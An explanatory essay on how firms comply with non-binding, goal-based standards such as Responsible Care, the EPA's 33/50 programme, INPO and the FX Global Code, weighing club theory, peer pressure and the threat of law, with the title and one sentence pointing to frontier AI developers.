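# How firms comply with non-binding, goal-based standards, and what that suggests for frontier AI developers

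## What a non-binding, goal-based standard is and what complying with it means

A standard is non-binding if breaching it carries no legal penalty in itself. It is goal-based if it states a result or an aim and leaves the firm to choose the means. Many standards are both, and chemical makers, listed companies, banks and the developers of the most capable AI systems all work partly under such standards. It is often hard to tell whether a firm has complied, because no court enforces these standards and their wording allows many ways to comply.

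One example is *Responsible Care*, a set of environmental codes that the Chemical Manufacturers' Association, an American trade group, made a condition of membership in 1989. At the time, as Nash recounts in *Industry Codes of Practice*, polls showed that much of the public thought the industry had no self-control. The codes cover six subjects, from emergency planning to product safety. The *Pollution Prevention* code (1990) lists fourteen practices that every member's programme must include. The sixth is "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", with a preference for producing less waste over recycling it, and for recycling over treating it. The practice specifies no amount or date. Companies should strive for cuts every year, but the code allows for increases in releases from new operations or higher production. It does foresee numerical goals for the most harmful pollutants, but companies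 choose those goals themselves.

The first question in the association's attached Q&A was whether the policy was voluntary or mandatory, and the association answered that adherence is an obligation of membership. In later answers, it let each company set its own priorities, proceed at its own pace, and continue cutting for as long as further cuts are technically and economically viable. So a member had to have a programme, but it could decide what the programme would achieve and could leave the association.

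Whether a standard binds is a separate question from what it prescribes. The first concerns the legal consequences for a firm that ignores the standard. On the second, *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. A rule can prescribe means, such as a particular technology or a step that workers must follow. It can prescribe a management process, so that the firm must study its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them. Or it can prescribe results and leave the method to the firm.

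One example of a management process is the system of hazard plans that the US Department of Agriculture imposed on meat and poultry plants in 1996. Each plant must trace the hazards at every stage of processing, find the points where it can control them, set its own limit for each point, monitor those limits, and keep records of what it did when something went wrong. Inspectors do not approve the plan in advance, but they can review it later and find the plant in violation if the plan is inadequate or the food is contaminated. The requirement to have a plan is legally binding, but the firm decides most of what the plan contains.

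In 1990, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 programme, a voluntary programme with numerical goals. The agency encouraged firms to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and by 50 per cent by 1995 (Coglianese and Nash, *Motivating Without Mandates*, 2016). These goals applied to the programme as a whole, and an individual firm only had to promise some reduction.

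| Standard | Legal penalty for breach? | What it prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| A statutory limit on a factory's emissions | Yes | A result, with a number |
| Hazard plans for meat and poultry plants | Yes | A management process |
| The 33/50 programme | No | A result, with a number for the programme as a whole |
| Responsible Care's pollution code | No | A management process, and a result without a number |

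All four are goal-based in the sense used here, because each lets the firm choose how to meet the aim. A law that told factories which filter to install would not be goal-based. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* also distinguishes rules aimed at one component of a problem from rules aimed at the whole problem. "Ongoing reduction" of everything a plant releases is close to the second kind, so its scope is broad and compliance with it is very hard to judge.

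Coglianese and Lazer argue that rules about management suit industries where firms differ a lot and outputs are hard to monitor. If they are right, standards of this kind will tend to be used where outsiders struggle to check what the standards achieve.

### Partly voluntary standards

*Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Coglianese and Borck, 2009) defines such programmes as encouraging firms to protect the environment "rather than mandating" it. Researchers usually sort them by who writes the terms: a government that invites firms to join, a government and an industry that negotiate, or an industry acting alone. Here, "voluntary scheme" means any of these, as well as codes and pledges that firms may join or decline. But often only one part of an arrangement is voluntary, and law or commercial pressure governs the rest.

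A firm may be free to depart from a standard but required to report that it has. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sets the rules for companies listed in London, and its *UKLR 6.6 Annual financial report* (2024) requires a listed company to state whether it complied with all relevant provisions of the UK Corporate Governance Code, a set of standards for how boards should work. If it did not, it must name the provisions, state the period of non-compliance for any continuing requirement, and publish its reasons. Auditors must review parts of the statement. Under this arrangement, called comply or explain, a board breaks no rule by rejecting a provision, but it breaks the listing rules if it does not disclose the rejection.

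Conversely, a firm may be free to join a standard but bound by it once it has joined. The Data Privacy Framework lets American organisations receive personal data from Europe if they certify that they follow a set of privacy principles. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a US Commerce Department notice in the Federal Register, describes the obligation to respond as "voluntary" and lists 4,575 respondents. Once an organisation has certified itself, though, the Federal Trade Commission can use the law on unfair or deceptive practices to act against it for failing to comply. The department also publishes a list of organisations it has removed, with the reason for each removal.

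The literature classes certain Dutch environmental covenants as voluntary agreements, but they were legally binding contracts to reach targets the state had already set. Harrison points this out in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* and warns against applying lessons from them to gentlemen's agreements.

Customers can also make a non-binding standard compulsory in practice. Nash reports that in 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their direct suppliers would need certification to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management systems. No law required this, but that probably made little difference to a parts maker with two large customers.

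### Four measures of compliance

"Did firms comply?" can mean at least four things, and studies that seem to contradict each other are often measuring different ones.

*Uptake* is the share of the relevant firms that join a scheme. *Ambition* is how demanding the scheme's target is compared with the public goal it is meant to serve. *Formal compliance* means having the documents, bodies and reports that the standard calls for. *Substantive compliance* means changing conduct so that it serves the standard's goal.

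The form that Responsible Care members returned each year shows the gap between the last two. For each of the fourteen practices, a company reported how many of its plants had reached each of six stages, from "no action" through developing a plan to "management practice in place" and then reassessment. The form did not record how many tonnes the plants released. A plant could presumably report honestly that the practice of "ongoing reduction" was in place in a year when its releases rose, because the code allowed for such years. The association collected figures on releases separately, from reports that federal law already required.

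From 1994 members could opt for an outside review of their management systems, but Nash explains that a reviewer would confirm that a company had a documented plan for transport accidents without evaluating whether the plan worked. Nash also describes a study of how 16 mid-sized firms had adopted the programme. Firms could have filled in the same form truthfully whether they were what the researchers called "drifters", where change went little further than writing down existing practices, or "leaders", where senior managers took charge and put significant resources into the programme.

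Researchers can often study only formal compliance because nobody recorded anything else. Harrison cites a European Commission study of 137 voluntary agreements from 1997. In 118 of them, firms had no duty to report their monitoring results, and in 47 they had no duty to monitor at all.

How the measures combine matters more than any one score. Suppose an industry has 100 firms that each release 1,000 tonnes of a pollutant a year, and the government wants to halve the total, a cut of 50,000 tonnes. Here are three invented schemes in which every member files every plan and report on time.

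| Weak point | Members | Target per member | Share of target delivered | Total cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | 90 | 500 tonnes | 10% | 4,500 tonnes |
| Ambition | 90 | 50 tonnes | 100% | 4,500 tonnes |
| Uptake | 9 | 500 tonnes | 100% | 4,500 tonnes |

Each scheme does well on three of the four measures but delivers 9 per cent of what the government wanted. That result is the product of uptake, ambition and delivery, so one low factor makes it small even when the others are high. Formal compliance is not one of those factors, and it is 100 per cent in every row, so the government cannot use it to tell which scheme it has or whether the scheme is working.

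*Using regulation as a last resort* (2015), a review by the RSPB, a British nature conservation charity, applies the same logic to 161 real schemes. It scores each scheme 0, 0.5 or 1 for uptake, ambition and achievement of targets, then multiplies the three scores. About 82 per cent of the schemes scored low on at least one measure. The method is crude because a single 0 reduces a scheme's total to 0, whereas the invented schemes above achieve a little rather than nothing. The data are also patchy, since the charity had enough information to score fewer than a fifth of the schemes on all three measures.

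The calculation is limited because it treats all firms as the same size. Coglianese and Nash report that firms that join voluntary programmes tend to be larger and to have higher toxic releases than those that stay out. If the nine members in the last row produced half of the industry's pollution and halved it, the total would fall by 25,000 tonnes, so 9 per cent uptake would achieve half the goal. Where the figures exist, uptake is better measured by members' share of the problem than by the number of firms.

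### The selection effect

The calculation so far credits the scheme with every tonne its members cut. That is usually too generous, because firms also cut pollution when they replace old equipment, save on materials, or obey an unrelated law. Harrison distinguishes three baselines for judging a programme. The most lenient is the level of pollution in an earlier year. A stricter one is "business as usual", meaning what the same firms would have done without the programme. The strictest is what they would have done under a different policy, such as regulation.

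The choice of baseline can determine whether a firm is judged to have complied. The 33/50 programme began in 1990 but measured progress from 1988, so firms could count cuts they had made before it existed.

Comparing members with non-members can mislead because of the selection effect: a difference between the two groups that existed before the scheme and that an observer mistakes for its result. Suppose members cut their releases by 10 per cent over five years and non-members by 4 per cent. The scheme may not have caused the six-point difference, because firms choose whether to join, and those that had already ordered cleaner equipment can join at almost no cost. If members would have cut 10 per cent anyway, the scheme caused none of that reduction.

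Self-selection can also make a scheme look less effective than it is. Poor performers may join to look like good ones (adverse selection), and a scheme that improved its members could then look useless when they are compared with cleaner outsiders. Harrison recalls a similar dispute over the energy conservation programmes of the 1970s, in which some analysts argued that self-selection inflated the measured benefits and another argued that it could hide them. Harrison thinks inflation is more likely for programmes that offer no subsidy, because firms that have already paid for their improvements are the most likely to sign up.

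Evaluators usually cannot run a randomised experiment to settle whether joining a scheme changes a firm's conduct, as Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih note in *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US*. Instead, they match each member with a non-member that looked similar beforehand, in size or industry for example, and compare how much each changed from before the scheme to after it. Or they look for an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a firm joins but does not otherwise affect its conduct, and estimate the scheme's effect using only the differences in membership that this variable produces.

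These methods have limits. Matching can only account for what has been recorded, which excludes a chief executive's private intention to cut pollution, and good instruments are scarce. Non-members can also be a poor comparison group, because a programme sometimes affects them too. In 2007, Ohio invited 100 of its largest emitters to join a voluntary programme, and 44 accepted. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton, 2016), by three EPA economists, combined matching with a before-and-after comparison and found that air emissions fell significantly among the invited plants, whether or not they joined. Members did cut more than non-members in one category, emissions already subject to the Clean Air Act. The regulator's letter seems to have prompted both groups to cut emissions, so a study that only compared joiners with refusers would have missed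 much of the reduction.

The Ohio result also raises the question of why firms respond to a standard they could ignore. There are three rival explanations. The first is that voluntary codes can govern firms on their own, because managers come to share a code's aims and because customers, investors and competitors reward firms that keep to it. The second is that firms comply because of the threat of law, for as long as they expect binding rules to follow if they don't. The third is that compliance is mostly superficial, and firms gain a good reputation from membership while changing little about what they do.

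## The case that voluntary codes can govern firms

Anyone who thinks voluntary codes can govern firms has to explain why a firm would pay for good conduct that the law doesn't require. Potoski and Prakash (2013) offer a detailed answer in *Green Clubs*, starting with a problem of information. Some firms would spend money on cutting pollution if customers, investors or regulators rewarded them for it, and some customers, investors and regulators would like to do so. But these outsiders can't see what goes on inside a factory, and a dirty firm can call itself clean, so the exchange mostly doesn't happen.

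A voluntary scheme can help by giving its members a brand. In economic terms, the brand is a club good, like a golf course, because the club can exclude non-members and one member's use doesn't reduce what is available to the others. Members of an environmental club get the brand mainly by doing what the club requires, and only to a small extent by paying fees. A firm could make the same promises alone, but outsiders would have less reason to believe it, because a firm can drop its own policy more easily than it can rewrite the rules of a large programme.

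The brand is worth something only if outsiders can infer from it how members behave. A club therefore needs demanding standards and ways to enforce them. Potoski and Prakash call outside audits, disclosure of information, and sanctions "swords." In the 1990s, Responsible Care had more than a hundred management practices but hardly any means of enforcing them. King and Lenox note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the association required no outside verification and had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes.

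### What a club has to get right

Potoski and Prakash see four collective-action problems in running such a club. In each, someone is tempted to take the benefit and leave the burden to others.

A voluntary code needs founders, but every chemical company gains if the industry's reputation recovers, so each has a reason to wait for the others to pay. Usually a few firms have so much at stake that they will pay more than their share. After the 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the large American companies found that individually they could do little to calm the public. Industry polls showed that people who lived more than a few miles from a chemical plant didn't distinguish one company from another.

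The club then has to attract members by offering them something that non-members don't get. Members might be able to charge higher prices, though the evidence for this is patchy. In one experiment that Potoski and Prakash cite, women were more likely to buy clothes if they knew that the maker belonged to a programme to reduce water pollution, but the information had no effect on men or on shoppers in outlet stores. Governments can offer more. The EPA promised members of its 33/50 programme no special treatment, but another study they cite found that inspection rates fell by 6.6 per cent for members and rose by 8 per cent for non-members. If firms noticed, part of the benefit of joining came from the regulator rather than the brand.

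A firm that joins a voluntary code may still fail to comply, and the right remedy depends on why. Audits and penalties suit a firm that shirks because it believes it can get away with it. But a small supplier that joined because a large customer insisted may lack the staff to do what it promised, and an audit will record that failure without fixing it.

Finally, a voluntary scheme needs outsiders to reward the firms that join. Investors may punish a chemical company for staying out but not reward it for joining, in which case membership becomes another cost of doing business. Consumers tell pollsters that they favour green products but rely on other people to buy them. Some schemes address this by adding a private benefit. Appliances with the EPA's Energy Star label, for example, also cut the buyer's electricity bill. Outsiders may also suspect that a sponsor will quietly weaken the standard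 once the brand is established, so some sponsors make their own rules hard to change, for instance by requiring large majorities.

Even a well-run club faces a trade-off between strictness and size. A stricter standard gets more out of each member and makes the brand more informative, but fewer firms will find it worth joining. Of the invented schemes in the previous section, one required each member to cut 50 tonnes and attracted 90 firms, while another required 500 tonnes and attracted 9. Both cut 4,500 tonnes in total. If membership falls in a straight line between those two points, a standard of 250 tonnes would attract 54 firms and cut 13,500 tonnes, three times as much as either scheme.

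Real sponsors don't know the shape of that line. Membership also affects the brand's value, since a label is worth little if nobody has heard of it and can't identify the leaders if every firm carries it. LEED, an American rating scheme for green buildings, avoids choosing a single point by offering four levels, from Certified to Platinum. Larger rewards don't necessarily bring in more members. Nash, in *Government Clubs*, found that the government programmes with the most significant regulatory benefits tended to have the fewest members, and attributed this to how agencies design them. Presumably an agency that offers real relief from regulation asks for a lot in return.

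Potoski and Prakash claim that a club can change conduct if its standards and its monitoring and enforcement rules ("swords") fit the firms it is trying to recruit and the outsiders it is trying to convince. This doesn't imply that most clubs work, and they count several failures, including Responsible Care.

### Pressure from peers

Club theory assumes that firms calculate their interests. Sociologists have argued that firms also respond to embarrassment, habit and example, so a code can work even without fines or expulsions. King and Lenox summarise three mechanisms behind this view before testing it on Responsible Care.

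One way a voluntary code can govern firms is through informal coercion. If a trade association reveals how companies compare with their rivals, even in a closed meeting of chief executives, the executive at the bottom of the list is embarrassed. A board member of the chemical industry's association called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association held thousands of meetings and other forums a year where leading firms could identify the laggards and pressure them.

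A code may also spread norms by changing what managers regard as part of their job. Responsible Care's codes on distribution and product stewardship extended a company's responsibility beyond its plant to the whole life of its products, and a manager who has absorbed that idea will act on it whether or not anyone is watching.

The remaining mechanism is imitation. Firms that meet to administer a code tell each other what works. They need no pressure to copy a better practice that also saves them money, but because imitation depends on that saving, it can't be relied on where good conduct costs more than it saves.

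The two accounts disagree about whether a scheme should publish its findings. In club theory, customers and investors lack information about firms, so a scheme has to publish its findings to be useful. In the sociological account, firms lack information about good practice, and publicity may do harm because managers will be less candid about their failures if the public can read about them, so keeping the findings secret can make sense.

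### Goals or rules

Both accounts explain why a firm might follow a non-binding standard, but not why the standard should state a goal and let the firm choose the method. The usual argument is that a firm knows its own operations better than any rule-writer does, and that a goal stays valid when the technology changes.

As offshore drillers moved into deeper water, America's detailed rules did not keep up. In 2010 BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that American regulators had no meaningful rules on how to cement a well or test the cement, although cementing matters enormously at the high pressures common in deep water. By then, Britain had for almost two decades required operators to set out their own hazards and controls in a document called a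 safety case. From 2004 to 2009, deaths per hour worked offshore were more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, even though many of the same companies worked in both.

Other differences between the two regions may explain some of that gap. More importantly, the British safety case is a legal requirement, so the comparison supports goals over detailed rules but is not evidence that non-binding goals work. Advocates of voluntary codes sometimes conflate the two claims.

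Julia Black, a legal scholar at the London School of Economics, has examined the argument most closely for finance, where the approach is called principles-based regulation. Supporters say broad principles leave room for innovation, and detractors call them lax. In *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, Black (2008) thinks such a regime can be effective and durable but identifies seven paradoxes that make it fragile. One is that principles give firms latitude in how they comply, yet firms unsure what a principle demands may take the most cautious reading or copy their neighbours, so that they all end up doing the same thing. Another is that principles lose their credibility if nobody enforces them, but heavy enforcement will drive firms to ask for detailed rules.

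Black worries most about trust. The regulator has to trust firms to interpret a principle in good faith, and firms have to trust the regulator not to punish a reasonable interpretation in hindsight. Principles can help build that trust, but Black argues that its core elements "have to already exist" for the system to work. Black's paper is dated September 2008, during the financial crisis, which damaged the reputation of principles-based regulation. In *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation*, Black (2010) wrote that the approach had taken "a severe battering" and that detailed rules had not done much better.

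### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Advocates of self-regulation cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an American body, more than any other. In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and two months later the utilities founded INPO. Rees reconstructed what followed in *Hostages of Each Other*, drawing on well over a hundred interviews. Officials told Rees that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident. Afterwards the utilities understood that a meltdown at any plant could ruin them all, hence the book's title.

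INPO's main tool is the plant evaluation. The National Commission, which studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry, described how these evaluations worked around 2010. A team of about 20 people examined each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third were employees of other utilities who joined for that one inspection. They spent two weeks on data from the site, two weeks at the site, and one or two more writing up and reviewing their findings. The team watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at how managers dealt with problems. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to aim at ticking boxes.

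INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and read out every grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. About 40 per cent of sites received a 1, and INPO congratulated them at a larger dinner. Because outsiders never learned the grades, the system fits the sociologists' picture of shame among equals much more closely than that of a brand that customers can reward.

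Insurance added a financial incentive to the shame. The utilities insure their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charged lower premiums to sites with better grades. No utility ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably have lost its cover.

INPO established its authority at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From late 1984 its inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including workers asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and more inspectors, but the utility's response didn't satisfy it. INPO's concerns prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, to order the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the utility's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

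Every organisation licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has continuously been a member of INPO, according to INPO's chapter in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). INPO now monitors plants continuously as well as visiting them, and members must act on its most serious warnings. INPO can suspend a member that persistently ignores it.

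Performance has improved too. The median plant is available to produce more than 93 per cent of its maximum output, and the National Commission reported that emergency shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation had fallen sharply since the 1980s. But emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows, and INPO admits that its aim of halving the number of serious events by 2030 is "proving to be challenging".

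It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every utility belongs to it and there are no non-members to compare them with. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive gives the utilities' own teams "the bulk of the credit". The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has complained that some inspections lacked rigour and that the industry pays for its own inspector.

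INPO stays out of lobbying. The American Petroleum Institute, by contrast, wrote safety standards for drilling while campaigning against regulation, and an industry representative told the National Commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". The commission wanted a body like INPO for the oil industry, but it expected difficulties because oil companies are more numerous and varied than nuclear utilities and have more technical secrets to keep from one another.

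### The FX Global Code

The foreign exchange market, where banks trade trillions of dollars of currency a day, is a less favourable setting for a voluntary code than nuclear power, because it has far more participants and they compete directly. In November 2014 regulators in Britain, the United States and Switzerland fined six large banks about $4.3 billion because their traders had shared confidential information about customers' orders, in some cases to manipulate benchmark exchange rates. Central banks and market participants then wrote a common code of conduct, the FX Global Code, and published it in May 2017.

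The code has 55 principles on matters such as ethics, handling orders and sharing information. It states that it imposes no legal or regulatory obligations and doesn't replace regulation. A firm adopts it by signing a Statement of Commitment, declaring that it has taken appropriate steps, given its size and the nature of its business, to act in line with the principles. The firm itself judges which steps are appropriate.

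Principle 17 shows how such a code can develop. A dealer that quotes a price electronically sometimes keeps a brief right, known as "last look", to reject the deal after the customer has asked for it. During that interval the dealer knows what the customer wants and could trade on that knowledge. The first version of the principle described such trading as likely to be inconsistent with good practice. The committee that maintains the code consulted the market and, by December 2017, had changed the wording to state that firms should not do it. Few legislatures would have acted within seven months. But the revision made the principle more like a rule, which suggests that firms wanted to know exactly what was allowed.

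Central banks did a good deal to get the code adopted. The Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Reserve Bank of Australia, among others, signed it and announced that they expected the banks they trade with to do the same. In 2019 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority formally recognised the code. Staff at British financial firms have a binding duty to observe proper standards of market conduct, and following a recognised code helps show they have met it.

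More than a thousand firms have signed, including the large dealing banks. Investment funds have been slower to sign, as have companies that use the market only to pay foreign bills or protect themselves against currency swings. Uptake is therefore high among the firms whose misconduct prompted the code, and anyone can check it on public registers. It is harder to tell whether the code has improved conduct. Firms assess their own compliance when they sign, the code doesn't require an audit, and the registers don't show how signatories trade. Banks also tightened their surveillance of traders after the fines, so even a clear improvement would be hard to attribute to the code.

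### The public authority in the background

Sceptics object that neither example really shows firms binding themselves. The NRC can close a nuclear plant, and INPO must ensure that the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules that a utility hasn't reported. Central banks choose whom they trade with, and the currency code followed billions in fines. Even *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's own trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, lists a strong independent regulator among the reasons for the improvement.

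The National Commission took a similar view, that self-policing can supplement government but never replace it, and gave two examples of what can happen when regulators step back. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008 as "fundamentally flawed", after Bear Stearns and others had badly misjudged their mortgage investments. The EPA similarly held off regulating coal ash while electric utilities followed their own voluntary plan, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee broke and released more than a billion gallons of it. These examples show that an industry's expertise and self-interest are not always enough, though they were chosen to make that point and can't show how often voluntary schemes fail.

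Defenders of self-regulation reply that federal regulation can't account for what INPO achieves beyond the law. The NRC checks whether a plant complies with federal rules, while INPO grades it against standards that often go further, so a plant can be legal and still receive a 3. Fear of a federal penalty doesn't explain well why a plant would work to improve that 3 to a 1. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Executives also describe the pressure. *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (Claims Journal, 2010) reports that Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at the company's two reactors but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

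INPO has also rarely turned to the regulator. By around 2000, when King and Lenox wrote, it had chosen to show the NRC its own assessment of a plant only twice. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a threat that works seldom has to be carried out, and it took a federal shutdown at Peach Bottom to convince utilities that INPO had power. The reply does establish the narrower claim that, where a regulator can close a plant, pressure from peers and insurers can get firms to do much more than the regulator requires. The currency code supports even that claim less, since the dealers with most to lose from displeasing a central bank were among the most willing to sign.

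New reactor companies offer a partial test of the nuclear case. They will answer to the NRC once they run commercial plants, but most have never built a reactor and lack the habits that utilities formed after Three Mile Island. Camacho reports that of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Several others said they might join later, and most are years from generating power, so it is too early to call this a refusal. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said the company couldn't fully commit to INPO's framework until it better understood what oversight the NRC would create.

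## The case that the threat of law does the work

A rival explanation is that firms comply voluntarily to avoid a law that would cost them more. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, quote the technical director of an American association of appliance makers, who thought the only way to escape regulation was to "move faster than the government". They also cite a 1995 newspaper report that six of Wall Street's biggest securities firms had agreed to tighten their controls on selling derivatives to head off legal restrictions. If this is right, a firm's effort depends mainly on how likely it thinks a law is and how much that law would cost it, and much less on its customers or peers.

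### What a threat is worth to one firm

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, model a regulator that offers a polluter an agreement to cut pollution by an amount *a*. If they can't agree, the legislature imposes a law with probability *p*. The firm compares the cost of the agreement, C(*a*), with the expected cost of refusing it, and accepts if

C(*a*) ≤ *p* × (cost of the law)

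Even a remote threat of law should produce some voluntary action, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Cutting *a* units costs a firm *a* squared, so each further unit costs more than the last, and the law would cost it 120. If the firm thinks the law has an even chance of passing, it will pay up to 60 to avoid it, which buys a cut of about 7.7 units. If it puts the chance at one in ten, it will pay up to 12, which buys a cut of about 3.5 units. The law is one-fifth as likely in the second case, but the most the firm will cut falls by only a little more than half, because the first units are the cheapest.

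The ceiling is the most the firm would accept, and the regulator may settle for less. Suppose the law would require the roughly 11 units that cost 120 and has an even chance of passing, so it would deliver 5.5 units on average. A regulator that cares only about that average gains from any agreement above 5.5 units, and the firm gains from any agreement below 7.7, so both gain from any agreement between those levels. Segerson and Miceli find that with a single firm a mutually beneficial agreement always exists. A higher probability of legislation generally raises the agreed cut, and a high enough probability can raise it to the level that is best for society, though this isn't guaranteed.

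A firm's response depends on its own estimate of *p*, the probability that a bill will pass. In this model, a chemical maker or an AI developer that doesn't believe a bill will pass has no reason to do anything about it. A government that publicly rules out legislation therefore weakens its own voluntary scheme, even if it doesn't change the scheme's text.

### Why some firms volunteer and others don't

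Many threats apply to a whole industry. German energy companies made climate agreements under threat of a carbon tax, and Norwegian firms made waste agreements under threat of a packaging tax. If some firms do enough to prevent the tax, the others avoid it too, so each firm would rather leave the work to others. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, asked whether this free riding makes such agreements impossible.

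A simplified example, again with invented numbers, illustrates their answer. An industry must cut 20 units in total or face a law that costs every firm 18. The firms that join an agreement split the cut equally, and each pays the square of its share. The other firms pay nothing.

| Members | Cut per member | Cost per member | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 25 | All four give up, because the law costs only 18 |
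| 5 | 4 | 16 | Nobody leaves and nobody joins |
| 6 | 3.3 | 11.1 | One leaves, because the other five will still meet the target |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | Members leave until five remain |

Exactly five firms comply. If one of them left, the remaining four would have to pay 25 each and would prefer the law, so the firm that left would pay 18 under the law instead of 16. An outsider has no reason to join, since it would go from paying nothing to paying 11.1. The number of complying firms is five whether the industry has ten firms or fifty. Dawson and Segerson prove more generally that the only stable group that meets the target is the smallest one whose members do at least as well as they would under the law.

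A scheme with low uptake can still meet its target, but at a higher cost than necessary. Suppose an industry has ten firms and the threatened law is a tax, under which each firm would cut two units at a cost of 4 and pay 14 to the treasury. The cuts would cost the industry 40 in total. If instead only five firms join an agreement and cut four units each, they achieve the same result but spend 80, because they make expensive cuts while their competitors skip cheap ones. The industry still prefers the agreement, since the tax would have cost it 180 including payments to the treasury. Dawson and Segerson conclude that the regulator in their model would never choose the agreement over the tax, although they leave out possible advantages of agreements, such as weaker political resistance.

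A harsher threat can mean fewer volunteers. If the law would cost each firm 50, three volunteers would be enough to avert it, at about 44 each. If it would cost only 4, all ten firms would have to volunteer, and they would save nothing by doing so.

The agreement may also never start. If no other firm has joined, a single volunteer would have to make the whole cut, at a cost of 400, so each firm is better off staying out. Dawson and Segerson expect firms to settle on the outcome that leaves none of them worse off and some better off, but their model doesn't determine which five will join, and each firm would rather stay out while five others make the cut. Segerson and Miceli are less optimistic and find that free riding can make an agreement less likely. Both views have some support. Dawson and Segerson cite a 1997 survey by the European Environment Agency, which found a lot of free riding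 by small and medium-sized firms in agreements run through trade associations. The agency thought this might not much affect the environmental results but could make the agreements unstable.

Unlike real firms, the firms in the model are identical. A large company with much to lose from a law has more reason to volunteer than a small one, which fits Coglianese and Nash's observation that members of voluntary programmes tend to be larger than non-members.

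### Pre-empting the law

In these models, the threat is a given. Maxwell and colleagues used a three-stage game to explain where it comes from and how firms can weaken it.

First, firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. They can't reverse this choice later, for example because they have built it into their plants. Consumers, who dislike both pollution and high prices, then observe the cut and decide whether to organise. Organising takes effort, because people have to learn how the pollution affects them, find others who care and agree on what to ask for. If they do organise, they lobby for stricter rules while the firms lobby against them, and the contest determines how much further the law makes firms cut. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods. Everyone anticipates the later stages, so the firms start by working out how much they must cut to keep consumers from organising.

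Firms can pre-empt a law because political fights are expensive. Suppose consumers facing an industry that has done nothing could win a law worth 100 to them, but winning it would cost them 30. They would gain 70 from the fight, so the firms can head it off by offering a cut that consumers value at 70, which is less than the law would require. The firms also save their own lobbying costs.

Maxwell and colleagues show that consumers can end up better off when firms make voluntary cuts to head off a law. If consumers fought for a law anyway, the legislature would demand less of an industry that had already acted, but its demand would fall by less than the voluntary cut, so the total cut would be larger. Consumers would also spend less on lobbying. Fighting might now be worth 75 to them instead of 70, so the firms have to offer 75 to prevent it, and consumers who accept are better off than if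 they had fought an industry that had done nothing.

That result holds only if lobbying by one side doesn't much change how effective the other side's lobbying is. It also counts the effort that consumers save, so the air may be dirtier than it would have been under the law. The comparison is with the law that real politics would produce. In this model, that law is weaker than the ideal one because a large number of consumers find it harder than a few firms to get each other to contribute. Voluntary action may move pollution control even further from the ideal.

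How much firms volunteer depends on how hard it is for the public to organise. If organising is very costly, firms face no threat and do nothing. As the cost falls, they start to volunteer and then do more. But if it falls far enough, volunteering enough to satisfy the public may cost firms more than fighting it, and they may stop volunteering altogether. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warn that a government which pays for consumer advocates could leave both firms and the public worse off. They also favour letting competitors coordinate their pollution cuts, which competition law might otherwise discourage, because firms acting separately free ride and so pre-empt regulation less often.

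The study tested whether a stronger threat produces more voluntary action, using figures on toxic releases in American states from 1987 to 1992. It covered the 17 chemicals in the EPA's 33/50 programme, which it describes as unregulated at the time, and divided each state's releases by the value of goods shipped by the seven industries that produced most of them. It measured the threat by the share of each state's population that belonged to the Sierra Club or the Natural Resources Defense Council, two large environmental groups. People might join such groups because their state is polluted, or move to clean states because they care about the environment, so the study predicted membership from instrumental variables such as education and voting.

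States with higher predicted membership had significantly lower releases per dollar of shipments and made larger cuts over the period. Total releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 40 per cent. The states that were dirtiest at the start generally improved the most, except for Montana, where releases per dollar didn't fall. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that the public there still found it too costly to organise.

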